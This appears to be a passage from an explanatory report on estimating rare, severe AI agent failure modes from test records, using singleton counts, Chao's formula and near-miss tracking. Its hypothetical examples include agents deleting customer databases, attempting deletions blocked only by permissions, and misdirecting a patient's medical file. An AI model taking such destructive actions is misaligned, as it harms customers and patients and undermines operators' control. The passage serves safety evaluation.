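None of these studies compares how often severe and mild AI failure modes occur, but we have good reasons to expect severe ones to be rarer. Developers train hardest against the worst behaviour and fix it first, so the severe modes that remain are mostly those that testing did not provoke. Severe harm also tends to require several things to go wrong together. For example, an agent that misunderstands an instruction can permanently destroy a customer's records only if it has permission to delete them and the customer has no backups.

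Severe modes are also more likely to be noticed and looked for. A customer who loses a database will complain, while one with a garbled table may just fix it. Red teams concentrate on serious harms, so a severe mode may cause a larger share of testers' failures than of customers'. But even if the one in 100,000 mode were ten times as common among testers' failures as among customers', there would still be a 90% chance that none of 1,000 test reports included it. If it were a hundred times as common, the chance would be 37%.

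A single failure mode can also vary in severity. An agent that emails the wrong person usually causes embarrassment, but it could cause serious harm if the attachment is a patient's medical file. Even with a complete list of failure modes, an estimate of future harm could be too low if the worst cases of a known mode haven't happened yet.

### Sorting the record by severity

The company can partly test premise E by comparing its singletons with its more common modes. Undiscovered modes are probably more like the singletons, since both are rare. Suppose four of the 60 known modes are severe, and three of those are singletons. Then three of the 18 singletons (17%) are severe, compared with one of the other 42 modes (2%), so the rarer modes look considerably more likely to be severe.

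But if severity were unrelated to frequency, three or more of the four severe modes would still be singletons about one time in 13, so the company has only weak evidence against premise E. Finding only one singleton among the four would have been equally weak evidence for it.

Estimates for the severe modes alone are no better. Three severe singletons in 1,000 reports put the chance that the next failure is both new and severe at 0.3%, or about one such failure a week. If the fourth severe mode is a doubleton, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points, so the true rate could be close to zero or more than twice the estimate. Chao's formula then gives at least 4.5 undiscovered severe modes, but the formula would divide by zero if the doubleton had one more report or one fewer. Even if none of the singletons had been severe, the company could rule out only rates above about 0.3%.

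Sorting by severity is more useful for deciding where to search. If all three severe singletons involve the agent's permission to change customers' files, the testers should look there next, regardless of the overall discovery curve.

The company can also get more data by recording how much harm each event could have done. If an agent tries to delete a database and fails only because it lacks permission, an analyst who rates actual harm would call the event trivial. Counting such near misses as severe might give the company 40 severe events to study instead of five. The company would then have to check how often near misses turn into real damage, because an attempt that permissions always block is much less dangerous than one that succeeds whenever a reviewer is tired.
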